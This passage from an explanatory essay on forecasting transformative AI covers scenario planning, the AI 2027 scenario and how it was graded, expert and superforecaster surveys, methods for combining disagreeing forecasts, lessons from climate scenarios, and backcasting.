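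The psychologist Philip Tetlock found the same problem among political experts. For his book *Expert Political Judgment*, he collected their forecasts over almost 20 years and found that they barely beat giving every outcome the same probability. The experts he called foxes, who drew on many ideas and changed their minds readily, did better than those he called hedgehogs, who applied one big idea to everything. He then had some of the experts work through scenarios for the break-up of Canada and the future of Japan's economy.

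The Canadian exercise took place around the time of a Quebec independence referendum. Collins recounts in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that the experts' probabilities added up to 100% when they answered the simple question. Tetlock then split the outcomes into narrower ones that combined election results, referendum results, the state of the economy and the bitterness of the dispute. The total rose to an average of 158%, and to 209% among foxes. Bet On It's *Mind Wide Open* reports that the experts also raised their probabilities for events that never happened, and that foxes who specialised in the subject were the worst affected. Hedgehogs' habit of dismissing odd ideas protected them.

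A common remedy is to scale the numbers back until they add up to 100%, but this doesn't restore the original judgment. Suppose an expert gives a country a 50% chance of breaking up and a 50% chance of surviving. She then imagines eight ways it could break up and two ways it could survive, and her totals rise to 120% and 60%. Dividing both by 180% gives 67% and 33%. Break-up has gained 17 percentage points because she imagined more ways it could happen. In Tetlock's exercise, scaling back left the foxes no more accurate than the hedgehogs.

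Tetlock's result is good evidence against using scenario workshops to estimate probabilities. It is weaker evidence against using scenarios to test a plan, because he scored the experts' probability estimates and not their decisions. Organisers of a later forecasting tournament kept scenarios in their training, but taught people to check that the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes added up to no more than 100%.

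### Multiplying a chain of steps

A planner who distrusts stories may go too far and list everything that has to happen, give each step a probability and multiply the probabilities. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) did this in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, written for a contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 between about 10% and 45%. Neither author was hostile to AI. Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at a drug company, and Sanders worked at OpenAI.

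They set a high bar, namely AI that does nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour. They estimated each step on the assumption that the earlier ones had succeeded:

| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
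| Companies build cheap, capable robots in quantity | 60% | 2.3% |
| Industry massively expands chips and power | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.7% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | 0.4% |
| Depressions don't derail progress | 95% | 0.4% |

The third step lowers the scenario's probability the most. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that computer hardware was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than a human brain and would improve at most a hundredfold within 15 years. The step therefore succeeds mainly if AGI needs far less computation than a brain. They thought it might, but they were very unsure, giving an 80% chance that AGI would need between a ten-thousandth of the brain's computation and ten thousand times as much.

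Multiplying like this is a serious mistake if the steps tend to succeed or fail together and the estimates ignore it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI research goes well, in which case each of ten steps has a 95% chance of succeeding. Otherwise, each step has a 25% chance. Any single step then has a 60% chance overall. Multiplying the ten 60% chances together gives 0.6%, but the chance that all ten steps succeed is about 30%.

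Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated this objection. They assumed, for example, that a world close to AGI would build chip factories and power plants far faster than today. They also argued that success at the early steps could make later ones harder, since governments would rush to regulate and a frightened rival might start a war. Whether they adjusted enough is still disputed. In the invented example, the second step's chance rises to 80% once the first has succeeded, and the third's rises to 90% once both have. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave robots a 60% chance and the expansion of chips and power a 46% chance, even assuming that AGI already existed and cost less than $25 an hour to run. Anyone who expects such AI to speed up engineering will find those figures low.

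A chain of steps can also leave out other routes to the same outcome. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders tried to avoid this by keeping their steps general, assuming only transistors, electricity and expensive factories. But their definition requires robots. AI that did most scientific research for $100 an hour without robots would not meet it, yet could still transform society, so their 0.4% estimate applies to a much narrower event than transformative AI.

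Since 2023 developers have made the most progress on the software steps, with AI completing longer and longer coding tasks, and the stock of AI chips has kept growing fast. But nobody has completed any of the inventions in the table. If a reader responds to this news by raising the first three probabilities to 90%, 80% and 50%, the product becomes 3.7%. That is nine times the original figure but still small, because the other seven steps multiply to only about 10%.

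Allyn-Feuer and Sanders conceded that a framework with ten factors is "almost fated to produce low odds". The way a forecaster divides up the future can affect her estimate more than what she knows about it. A chain of ten steps has eleven possible endings, since it either succeeds or first fails at one of the ten. Treating these endings as equally likely gives a 1 in 11 chance of success, or 9%. Someone else could list ten routes to AGI and one future without it, count the same way and get 91%. Few people would count this crudely, but support theory predicts a milder version of the effect, because a list of ten obstacles brings ten kinds of failure to mind.

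### AI 2027 and its dates

AI 2027 is a long, detailed story, and a reader can make either mistake with it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published it with four co-authors in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research, and a Chinese rival called DeepCent. During 2027, OpenBrain's systems go from automating all coding to superintelligence. The opening, reprinted in climateerinvest's *The AI 2027 Report* (2025), describes the scenario as the team's best guess, based on trend extrapolations, wargames, expert feedback, experience at OpenAI and earlier forecasting successes.

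A best guess can still be improbable. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author of AI 2027, says that vague statements are more likely to be true than detailed ones, but he thinks it is valuable to work through specific hypotheses even when a particular one is unlikely. He and his co-authors wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at their chosen level of detail.

The co-authors did not agree on the title year either. Lifland says the story's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. When it came out, co-author Scott Alexander announced it on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in a post titled *Introducing AI 2027* and subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". In February 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. Kokotajlo expected superintelligence about one year after coding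 was fully automated, and Lifland expected it about two years after.

The timeline model behind these dates relies on the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete. One reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* objected that software engineering involves much more than separate tasks, so a date for self-improving AI based on them will be flawed. The objection is serious because AI could keep completing longer tasks on schedule and still be unable to run a research project. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes a similar disagreement between Lifland and the company Mechanize. People who expect equally fast benchmark gains can still disagree about when human-level AI will arrive, because they disagree about how much benchmarks reveal.

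The AI 2027 team also shared a graph in 2025 that mistakenly showed the wrong curve for coding tasks. Progress by early 2026 was at 0.66 times the pace of that curve, so a critic who used the published graph would have found AI 2027 a third behind schedule. Progress was slightly ahead of a central curve from the model itself, at 1.04 times its pace.

### Scoring a story

A grader can check the pace, direction and individual claims of a scenario that has no probabilities attached, but can't give it a single score. Lifland and Kokotajlo made these checks on their own scenario, AI 2027, in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026).

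Pace compares how fast things moved in reality with how fast they moved in the story. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion in April 2025, and the story had the leading company reach $500 billion by June. OpenAI reached that value in October. The increase took about six months instead of about two, or roughly a third of the predicted pace. Across the quantitative predictions, the graders put progress in 2025 at about 65% of the story's pace.

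| Prediction in AI 2027 | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The 65% depends on how the graders grouped the predictions. They averaged within categories first because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. Counting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The graders prefer the lower figure because they learn less from computing power than from capabilities. That is a sensible reason, but another grader could reasonably have weighted the predictions differently.

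One of the lowest scores, 17%, came mainly from a change in the starting point. AI 2027 assumed that AI was already speeding up research noticeably in early 2025. The authors lowered their estimate for that period after the trial in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. By the end of 2025, they thought AI was helping about as much as they had originally believed it was in early 2025, so there had been almost no progress measured from the old starting point. One of the graders explained this in a comment at Second Thoughts and said they hadn't been sure how to handle it.

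In the story, full coding automation comes about 21 months after publication and superintelligence about 33 months after. Dividing both figures by the pace of 0.65 moves the transition to between late 2027 and mid-2029. The graders moved it further, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, because they expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow down.

Later evidence from 2026 is more favourable to the scenario. The grader at Second Thoughts said revenue had moved further ahead of the prediction since the grading and valuation had roughly caught up. In AI 2027, AI multiplies the pace of software research by 1.9 by the end of 2026. METR's later figure for the speed-up at Anthropic was also 1.9, but the match is partly a coincidence, because METR measured gains on a capability index at one company and didn't attribute all of the acceleration to AI.

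The story predicted the general direction of events well. It described AI agents that impressed people in demonstrations, often failed in practice and changed programming before most other work, and the graders found most such descriptions on track. But some were easy to get right, and the graders admit that one passage, about how companies train models, was already true when they published it. Other passages are too vague to grade. One reader complained that the authors never defined "frequently" in a claim about how often companies would update their models.

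A rival set of predictions tests a scenario better than its writers' own grading does. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), written by a sceptic, predicted that by the end of 2027 nothing particularly scary would have happened and AI would still not be "meaningfully self-improving". Both sides can check these claims afterwards, but they may still disagree about the result. METR's finding at Anthropic could count as meaningful self-improvement, or as people working faster with better tools. A numerical threshold would have settled the question, such as the rate of progress that AI has to cause before the sceptic concedes.

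### An earlier scenario by the same author

Kokotajlo's reputation as a scenario writer comes largely from "What 2026 Looks Like", a 2021 blog post that described the next five years of AI. Astral Codex Ten jokes that he got everything right, then lists exceptions. He expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda that did not happen.

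Two of these errors concern dates. On chips and Diplomacy, he predicted the right events but expected them too late, whereas AI 2027 predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred. A planner who had used his scenario to prepare for export controls would have benefited, but less than she hoped, because the controls came more than a year earlier than it predicted. The propaganda prediction would still have been wrong with a different date.

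This record is encouraging but hard to interpret. Alexander was praising a colleague, and people remember the post partly because it did well. Many others wrote about the future of AI in 2021, so somebody was likely to come close. If other well-informed people at the time would have found the post unsurprising, its success reflects the knowledge of a small community more than the skill of one author, though planners outside that community could still have learned from it.

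### Stories that change events

A published scenario can alter the events it describes. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, count this among the limits of current forecasting methods. A company that reads that its rivals will automate research in 2027 may hurry to do so first, and investors who believe the scenario may fund it. A government that reads it may impose rules that delay every company. Some authors want this influence. Kokotajlo and his co-authors hoped AI 2027 would help people prepare, and a normative scenario like AI 2040 has little purpose unless people act on it.

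When people act on a warning, it becomes very hard to judge how accurate the warning was. Suppose a scenario's author gives a disaster a 30% chance if nobody acts, and 10% once the scenario has prompted governments to act. A sceptic thinks the chance was only 5% all along. If no disaster happens, the author had given that outcome a 90% chance and the sceptic 95%, so it hardly favours either of them. If governments had ignored the scenario, the author would have given that outcome only 70%, and it would have been stronger evidence against him.

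Nobody can rerun 2025 without AI 2027 to see how much the scenario changed events. Authors can reduce the problem by saying what each claim depends on. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts for a related reason. An official who hears that an event has a 20% chance learns little about whether her decisions would change that chance. An author might write that AI companies have a 40% chance of automating most of their research by 2030 if governments leave them alone, and a 15% chance if governments restrict the largest training runs. A grader can then see which condition held and judge the author on the forecast for that condition.

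## Should scenarios be given probabilities, and where would the numbers come from?

Planners can sensibly give probabilities to events and to broad groups of futures, such as all those in which AI outperforms experts at almost everything by 2030. Giving one to a single detailed story is of little use, because the chance of the whole story coming true is close to zero. Many scenario planners object even to probabilities for broad groups, and climate scientists have argued for two decades about whether to give scenarios probabilities. Forecasts for AI exist, but their dates differ by decades, both because forecasters disagree and because they have answered different questions. The method chosen to combine their forecasts can by itself determine whether a future counts as fringe.

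### The dispute

Planners in the Shell tradition generally leave probabilities out. They worry that a board shown three scenarios marked 60%, 30% and 10% will plan for the first and ignore the other two, which is the single-forecast planning that scenarios were meant to replace. They also think nobody knows enough to assign the numbers. A card player can work out the chance of drawing an ace because she knows which cards are in the pack. Nobody has a comparable list of possible outcomes for AI in 2035, so a figure like 23% suggests knowledge that doesn't exist.

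Critics reply that anyone who acts on a set of scenarios has already weighted them. A ministry that spends nearly all its preparation budget on the steady-progress scenario has made some judgment about fast progress, even if it never wrote it down. Nobody can check whether unwritten weights add up to 100%, compare them with a colleague's, or correct them afterwards.

Wack came close to giving his "three-miracles" scenario a probability when he argued against it by citing the 30% odds of a large discovery in each oil province. With five independent provinces, the chance of a large discovery in all of them would be 0.3^5, or about 0.2%, so his managers almost certainly saw how unlikely the scenario was.

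Many sets of scenarios are also poorly suited to probabilities, which add up to 100% only if exactly one of the scenarios must happen. GO-Science says its five scenarios are not mutually exclusive, because the real future will mix elements of several and could move from one into another. A planner can get round this by giving a probability to an event that either happens or doesn't, such as "AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2030". The Take-Off scenario then represents all the futures in which that event happens.

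### What happened in climate science

In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100 and declined to call any more likely than the others. Climate modellers used the scenarios to project warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C by 2100.

The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in the journal Nature in 2001, arguing that policymakers needed to know how likely the top of that range was and would have to guess if the specialists didn't tell them. He also showed that the apparent chance of passing a dangerous temperature depended heavily on how the scenarios were combined with the climate models.

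Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, refused to give them probabilities. They replied that probabilities in the natural sciences rest on repeated measurements, and that social scientists have nothing similar for the population, technology and politics of a whole century. They feared that experts' guesses would be mistaken for science and hide how uncertain everyone was.

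Other people soon supplied the missing probabilities. That same summer, Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper assumed in Science that all the scenarios were equally likely, and calculated a 90% range for warming of 1.7 to 4.9°C. The assumption was transparent, but it made the probability of high emissions depend on how many of the scenarios happened to have high emissions.

The next generation of climate scenarios had a worse problem, because many studies described its highest pathway as "business as usual", the future that would arrive if governments did nothing more. That pathway, RCP8.5, was one of four published in 2011, and its developers had placed it near the top of the range in the research literature. In Nature in 2020, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters criticized the "business as usual" label and urged researchers to call RCP8.5 an unlikely worst case. It required coal use to grow about fivefold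 by 2100 and led to nearly 5°C of warming, while existing policies pointed to about 3°C.

Christopher Schwalm and colleagues disagreed later that year, arguing that total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 had stayed within 1% of RCP8.5 and that it was still a useful guide up to the middle of the century. Severe warming could also occur with lower emissions if the climate proved more sensitive than expected or thawing soils released more carbon. A low probability for RCP8.5's emissions therefore does not imply an equally low probability for the damage they would cause.

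The IPCC has since moved partway toward giving probabilities. Its 2021 report did not assess how likely the scenarios were, but noted that the likelihood of emissions as high as RCP8.5's was considered low. A group led by Detlef van Vuuren, which designed the newest scenarios for climate models, calls emissions as high as those in the old top scenario implausible, citing cheaper renewable energy, climate policy and recent trends. The group has replaced that scenario with a lower one, but still puts no percentages on the scenarios that remain.

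This history supports Schneider on one point, because readers did supply their own weights and some were poor. But it does not show that percentages issued in 2000 would have been good, since few specialists foresaw how cheap solar power would become. The percentages would have needed regular revision, as the label "implausible" did.

Grübler and Nakicenovic were right that emissions depend on choices people have yet to make, and so does the future of AI. GO-Science's scenarios assume that the UK government does not intervene, so that departments can use them to test interventions. A probability for Take-Off would mean little unless it was also conditional on the government not intervening.

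### The official AI scenarios

None of the main official sets of AI scenarios includes probabilities. GO-Science treats likelihoods as outside the scope of its work. It argues that under deep uncertainty, where even the range of possibilities is unknown, collecting data or calculating probabilities cannot resolve the uncertainty.

In March 2025, the OECD's expert group on AI futures discussed a plan for four mutually exclusive scenarios, ranging from a plateau to transformative advances (OECD, 2025). The plan included gathering evidence for and against each scenario and assessing their relative likelihood. But Hobbs and colleagues published the resulting scenarios in February 2026 without probabilities, explaining that the uncertainties made likelihoods difficult to assign. They did report that the specialists they consulted mostly expected AI in 2030 to perform at the levels described in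 the two middle scenarios, Progress Slows and Progress Continues. This suggests that the specialists considered those two more likely than the outer two, but it doesn't show how much more likely.

The OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* notes that this work fed into the International AI Safety Report 2026. That report likewise treats slower, steady and faster progress up to 2030 as plausible and assigns no probabilities to them.

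Scenario writers who decline to give probabilities still make judgments about them. GO-Science lists among its key findings that AI systems will "likely" operate more autonomously by 2030. British intelligence analysts use a scale on which "likely" means 55–75%, so a civil servant might reasonably read the word that way, whether or not GO-Science meant it. The choice of scenarios can also reflect a judgment of probability. Hobbs and colleagues include a scenario in which progress stalls and GO-Science does not, so they appear to disagree about how probable a stall is.

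### Who gives numbers

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the largest regular exercise, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which questions AI scientists, people in industry and policy, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty, so a single figure for "what experts think" omits both.

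The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's forecasts, made in April and May 2026, of when AGI will arrive. To count as AGI, a commercial system had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming they did agree, the expert median for the year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, and their median year was 2047.

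A headline saying that experts expect AGI in 2050 would leave out the condition. Multiplying the two answers gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 40% chance by 2050. The estimate is rough because the medians of two separate questions may not match any one person's answers. On this panel's view, AGI is therefore less likely than not to arrive within 13 years, but the probability is well above the 10% that marks a fringe timeline.

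The same panel's forecasts look bolder when the question is about AI's effects. The institute asked where AI would rank by 2040 on the statistician Nate Silver's scale of technologies, on which electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, experts gave AI a 35% chance of ranking at level 8, 24% at level 9 and 11% at level 10. The last two add up to a 35% chance that AI will matter at least as much as farming did, and superforecasters put that chance at 31.5%. Among people who answered the question twice, nine months apart, the average expected level rose by 0.2 for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters.

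A separate study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public on similar questions between October 2025 and February 2026 (summarised in Wladawsky-Berger, 2026). The economists gave a 14% chance that a "rapid progress" scenario would best match the world of 2030, and a 47% chance that a moderate one would. In the moderate scenario, AI already runs semi-autonomous laboratories.

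The research group AI Impacts surveys people who publish at the main AI conferences. In its 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, the median date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2047, compared with 2060 in the 2022 survey. Metaculus lets anybody forecast and combines the answers. It has a question on a "weakly general" AI, which has to pass several written tests and play an old video game. A harder question also requires the AI to assemble a model car. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasts of this type have fallen from about 50 years away to about five.

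The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, uses a model and a few people's judgment to forecast when an "Automated Coder" will arrive. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. That August update moved the group's dates slightly earlier. One judgment can matter a good deal in such a model. Earlier in the year, the group explained, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of how long a task an Automated Coder would have to manage from three years to one, because a new Claude model had impressed him.

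| What has to happen | Who answered | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AI is so useful for coding that the leading company would sooner lose its engineers | Kokotajlo and Lifland, February 2026 | 2029 and early 2030s |
| One system passes written tests and plays a video game | Metaculus users, July 2026 | 2028 |
| One system also assembles a model car | Metaculus users, July 2026 | 2032 |
| AI beats top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | LEAP experts, spring 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
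| Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | AI researchers, 2023 | 2047 |
| Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | AI researchers, 2023 | 2116 |

Much of the apparent disagreement in this table arises because the left-hand column lists different events. Before looking at the dates, a planner should choose the row that most resembles the event she has to prepare for. An agency worried about automated hacking may need only the first row, while a pensions ministry may care most about the last.

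### How wording moves the answers

The AI researchers put the last two rows 69 years apart, even though an occupation is made of tasks and the dates seem as if they should be nearly the same. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) describes a similar gap in 2016, when researchers gave medians of 45 and 120 years to two versions of a question that were meant to be logically equivalent. Respondents may have had reasons for answering differently. A person asked about surgeons might think of patients who insist on a human, whereas the word "tasks" doesn't bring anyone in particular to mind. But a planner can't tell which answer better reflects what respondents believe.

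Sarma and colleagues report that asking about the same definition in different ways can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years. Answers also depend on who is asked. Gruetzemacher and colleagues surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018 and got 164 complete responses. Attendees of the conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates than those at the two general conferences, perhaps because people who expect such AI soon are more likely to go.

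Survey answers can be misreported as probabilities, as happened with LEAP's question about slow, moderate and rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. But the survey had asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for what had happened. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, compared this to treating a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote as a 55% chance that she will win the election.

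An example adapted from titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose a respondent thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to recognise it. If it doesn't, she expects 20% to choose "rapid" anyway. Her average forecast of the vote is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

That is the best answer if the organisers score her by squared error, as LEAP does. If they scored by absolute error, her best answer would be 20%, the vote she expects in the more likely case. Neither figure is her probability of rapid progress. At least one superforecaster on the panel admitted he had misread the question, and others probably did too.

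The institute corrected its wording but defended asking respondents to predict a vote. The organisers can count the votes in 2030 and reward accurate forecasters, even if people still argue about whether progress was rapid. titotal accepted that this was useful and proposed also asking respondents directly how likely rapid progress is. A planner who wants a weight for a fast scenario needs answers to the direct question. She can use the vote predictions to learn how far respondents trust their colleagues.

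Bouchard also objected that respondents who expected much slower progress had no option to choose. Even in the slow scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a skilled person eight hours, and household robots could load a dishwasher. Bouchard put the chance of that scenario by 2030 well below 0.1%, and the label "slow" may have pushed respondents' answers upwards. One of the institute's researchers replied that "best match" also covers anything slower, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already arrived. The programming part of the scenario soon looked modest, though the household robots did not. By February 2026, AI could manage 12-hour coding tasks in METR's tests, although those tasks are tidier than most freelance jobs.

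Very small probabilities are the hardest to elicit. In a 2023 survey by the institute, the median answer for the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people replied in percentages. It was 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times smaller, when they replied in the form "1 in X" next to examples such as being struck by lightning. Most people have no settled number in mind for such an event, so their answer depends on the format. This is a good reason to distrust any precise probability for a fringe scenario, including a reassuringly low one.

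### Combining forecasters who disagree

Suppose one forecaster gives a fast scenario 1% and another gives it 50%. The plain average is 25.5%. An alternative is the geometric mean of the odds. The planner turns each probability into odds (1 to 99 and 1 to 1), multiplies them, takes the square root and turns the result back into a probability:

√(1/99 × 1) ≈ 0.1005, and 0.1005 ÷ 1.1005 ≈ 9.1%

If "fringe" means under 10%, the scenario is a serious possibility by the first method and fringe by the second, even though neither forecaster has changed her mind.

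The plain average suits a planner who thinks one of the two forecasters has the right picture of the world but can't tell which. It is the mixture formula used earlier for doubt about the pace of progress, with forecasters in place of scenarios. If there is an even chance that the second forecaster is right, the fast scenario must have a probability of at least 25%, however sure the first forecaster is that it won't happen.

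The average also stays consistent when somebody splits a category. Suppose the first forecaster gives slow, steady and fast progress 90%, 9% and 1%, and the second gives them 10%, 40% and 50%. The average for fast progress is still 25.5%. If a planner instead takes the geometric mean for each category and scales the results to add up to 100%, fast progress gets 12.6%. It got 9.1% when slow and steady progress were a single "not fast" category. This makes the geometric mean awkward for scenario planners, who often redraw their categories.

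Supporters of the geometric mean of the odds argue that it gives the same answer whether a planner combines the forecasts before or after updating on new evidence, while a simple average may not. Suppose both forecasters see a result that is ten times as likely if the fast scenario is true. Their probabilities rise to 9.2% and 90.9%, which average 50%. A planner who averaged first and then updated her 25.5% would get 77%. A supporter of averaging can reply that the second forecaster had given the result a higher probability beforehand and so should now get more weight. If the planner adjusts the weights accordingly, which few planners do, the average of the updated forecasts is also 77%.

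There is also some evidence for the geometric mean. Ville Satopää and colleagues found in 2014 that taking the geometric mean of forecasters' odds, then pushing the result further from 50%, beat the plain average on a large set of geopolitical forecasts. The push makes sense if forecasters hold different evidence, because people who lean the same way for separate reasons should be more confident together than any of them is alone. But AI forecasters largely read the same benchmark charts, although Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions. Pushing their pooled forecast further from 50% would count that shared evidence more than once. The geopolitical questions also resolved within a year or so, and few resembled the arrival of transformative AI.

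The two methods give different forecasters the most influence. If the sceptic in the example lowered her 1% to 0.001%, the average would barely move, from 25.5% to 25.0%, but the geometric mean would fall from 9.1% to 0.3%. If she said zero, the geometric mean would be zero whatever the other forecaster said. This is a serious weakness for fringe scenarios because, as the extinction survey showed, people are worst at telling 1% from 0.001%. The average has the opposite weakness, since one alarmed forecaster among ten can keep a scenario above 5% even if the other nine have excellent reasons to dismiss it.

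The median avoids both problems by ignoring how extreme the outliers are. With five forecasters at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 50%, the median is 5%, the geometric mean of the odds gives 6.1% and the average is 13.6%. With only two forecasters, the median is the same as the average. Outliers can also raise the average when people forecast dates. In the 2018 conference survey, respondents gave the year by which they thought there was a 50% chance of a broadly capable system that could do 99% of human tasks. The median answer was 50 years away and the mean was 106, because a few people gave answers that were centuries away.

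When forecasts are close together, the rule for combining them hardly matters. In a small survey by METR (2025), specialists gave a 20% chance that the rate of AI progress would triple, and superforecasters gave 8%. The average is 14%, and the geometric mean of the odds gives 13%. A planner can calculate both, and if they fall on the same side of every threshold she cares about, she needn't choose between them. If they fall on different sides of a threshold, the average is safer for deciding whether to keep a scenario in the set, because it preserves a minority view that may be right. The geometric mean has the better record for betting on many short-term questions.

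### Who deserves more weight

A planner can give some people's estimates more weight than others'. In the example of 1% and 50%, the sceptic would need about 82% of the weight to bring the arithmetic average below 10%. Giving the sceptic that much weight assumes they know much more than the other person, and attempts to settle who knows more have had little success.

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute had specialists and superforecasters debate each other, but the two groups still disagreed at the end. According to Hadshar, 169 forecasters, about half from each group, took part in four stages over four months. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The gap probably came from deeper assumptions, such as whether to start from humanity's long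 record of survival or from the novelty of machines that can outthink people. If one side had only lacked facts, months of exchanging them should have narrowed the gap.

Nobody can score those answers yet, but some of the tournament's shorter-range questions have resolved. In July 2025 AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad. Three years earlier, the superforecasters had given this only a 2.3% chance and the experts only 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025). A planner who initially trusted the two groups equally, and judged them on this question alone, would now place about 79% of her trust in the experts (8.6 divided by the sum of 8.6 and 2.3).

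She should hesitate to go that far, because one surprise can decide many benchmark questions at once. The same new training method raises scores in mathematics, programming and science, so a group that was wrong on ten such questions may have made only one mistake. Experts also have not always been too cautious. Six years after the 2016 survey, in which 352 researchers estimated when 32 AI milestones would be reached, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged their forecasts about right overall.

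Recent forecasts have mostly missed by underestimating AI progress. In spring 2026, LEAP's experts and superforecasters expected the longest coding task that AI could complete with 80% reliability to reach about three and a half hours by the end of the year, up from one and a half. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of three hours and six minutes. People who have repeatedly been surprised by fast progress should raise their next forecasts, and if they don't, their critics should adjust those forecasts for them.

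Whether a forecaster is an expert or a superforecaster is a poor guide to whose forecasts will next prove wrong. In an earlier wave of the panel, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* found that the two groups mostly agreed, and that experts tended to predict more progress where they did not. By spring 2026, superforecasters gave earlier medians than experts for AGI and for eight-hour coding tasks, which they expected in 2028 and experts in 2030. A planner would do better to check individual forecasters' records on similar questions.

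Even a good record of predicting benchmark scores is only limited evidence that a forecaster is right about human-level AI. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict higher scores on a hard mathematics benchmark in 2025, so high scores are some evidence in their favour. But one year of rapid progress on benchmarks can't settle the dispute over how much benchmarks reveal about human-level AI.

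A planner may also need different people for different parts of a forecast. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger et al., 2026) found that experts' disagreement about the economy came mainly from what they thought highly capable AI would do to it, and less from how soon they expected such AI. So even if a labour ministry settled on a probability of rapid progress, most of the disagreement would remain. The ministry could get that probability from people with a record of forecasting AI, and ask labour economists what would follow from rapid progress. The economists in the study, for example, predicted that if progress was rapid, job retraining would raise participation in the US labour force by one percentage point, or about 2.8 million people.

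## What is backcasting, and what does it offer for AI?

Backcasting starts from a future that somebody wants and works backwards to the steps that would have to come before it. It can show planners what they have to do now to keep that future possible, even if they can't agree on how likely it is, but it can't be used to estimate that likelihood. It is also harder to apply to AI, because its inventors designed it for changes that take decades and fast AI progress might leave only a year or two.

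### From energy policy to a general method

In 1976 the American physicist Amory Lovins compared two energy futures for the United States in the journal Foreign Affairs. The first extended existing policy and relied on building more and more large power stations. In the second, which he called the "soft path", efficiency and renewable sources would replace nearly all fossil fuels by about 2025. Lovins chose the second future because he thought it desirable, then asked what the country would have to do to reach it.

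As a prediction, the soft path was badly wrong about fuels, since coal, oil and gas still supply about four-fifths of US energy. It was much closer on total energy use, which grew far more slowly than official forecasters expected. But Lovins was recommending the soft path, and the US mostly did not follow it.

The Canadian researcher John Robinson named the method in a 1982 article, "Energy backcasting". He distrusted energy forecasts partly because they could bring about what they predicted. A company that expects demand to rise builds power stations, and then has an incentive to sell the extra power. *Futures under glass* (Robinson, 1990) proposes backcasting for changes that take 20 to 100 years and calls it a recipe for people who hate to predict. *Back to the Future* (Damsø et al., 2014), an article on planning a low-carbon energy system, cites his view that backcasters are not concerned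 with which futures are likely.

### When the method fits

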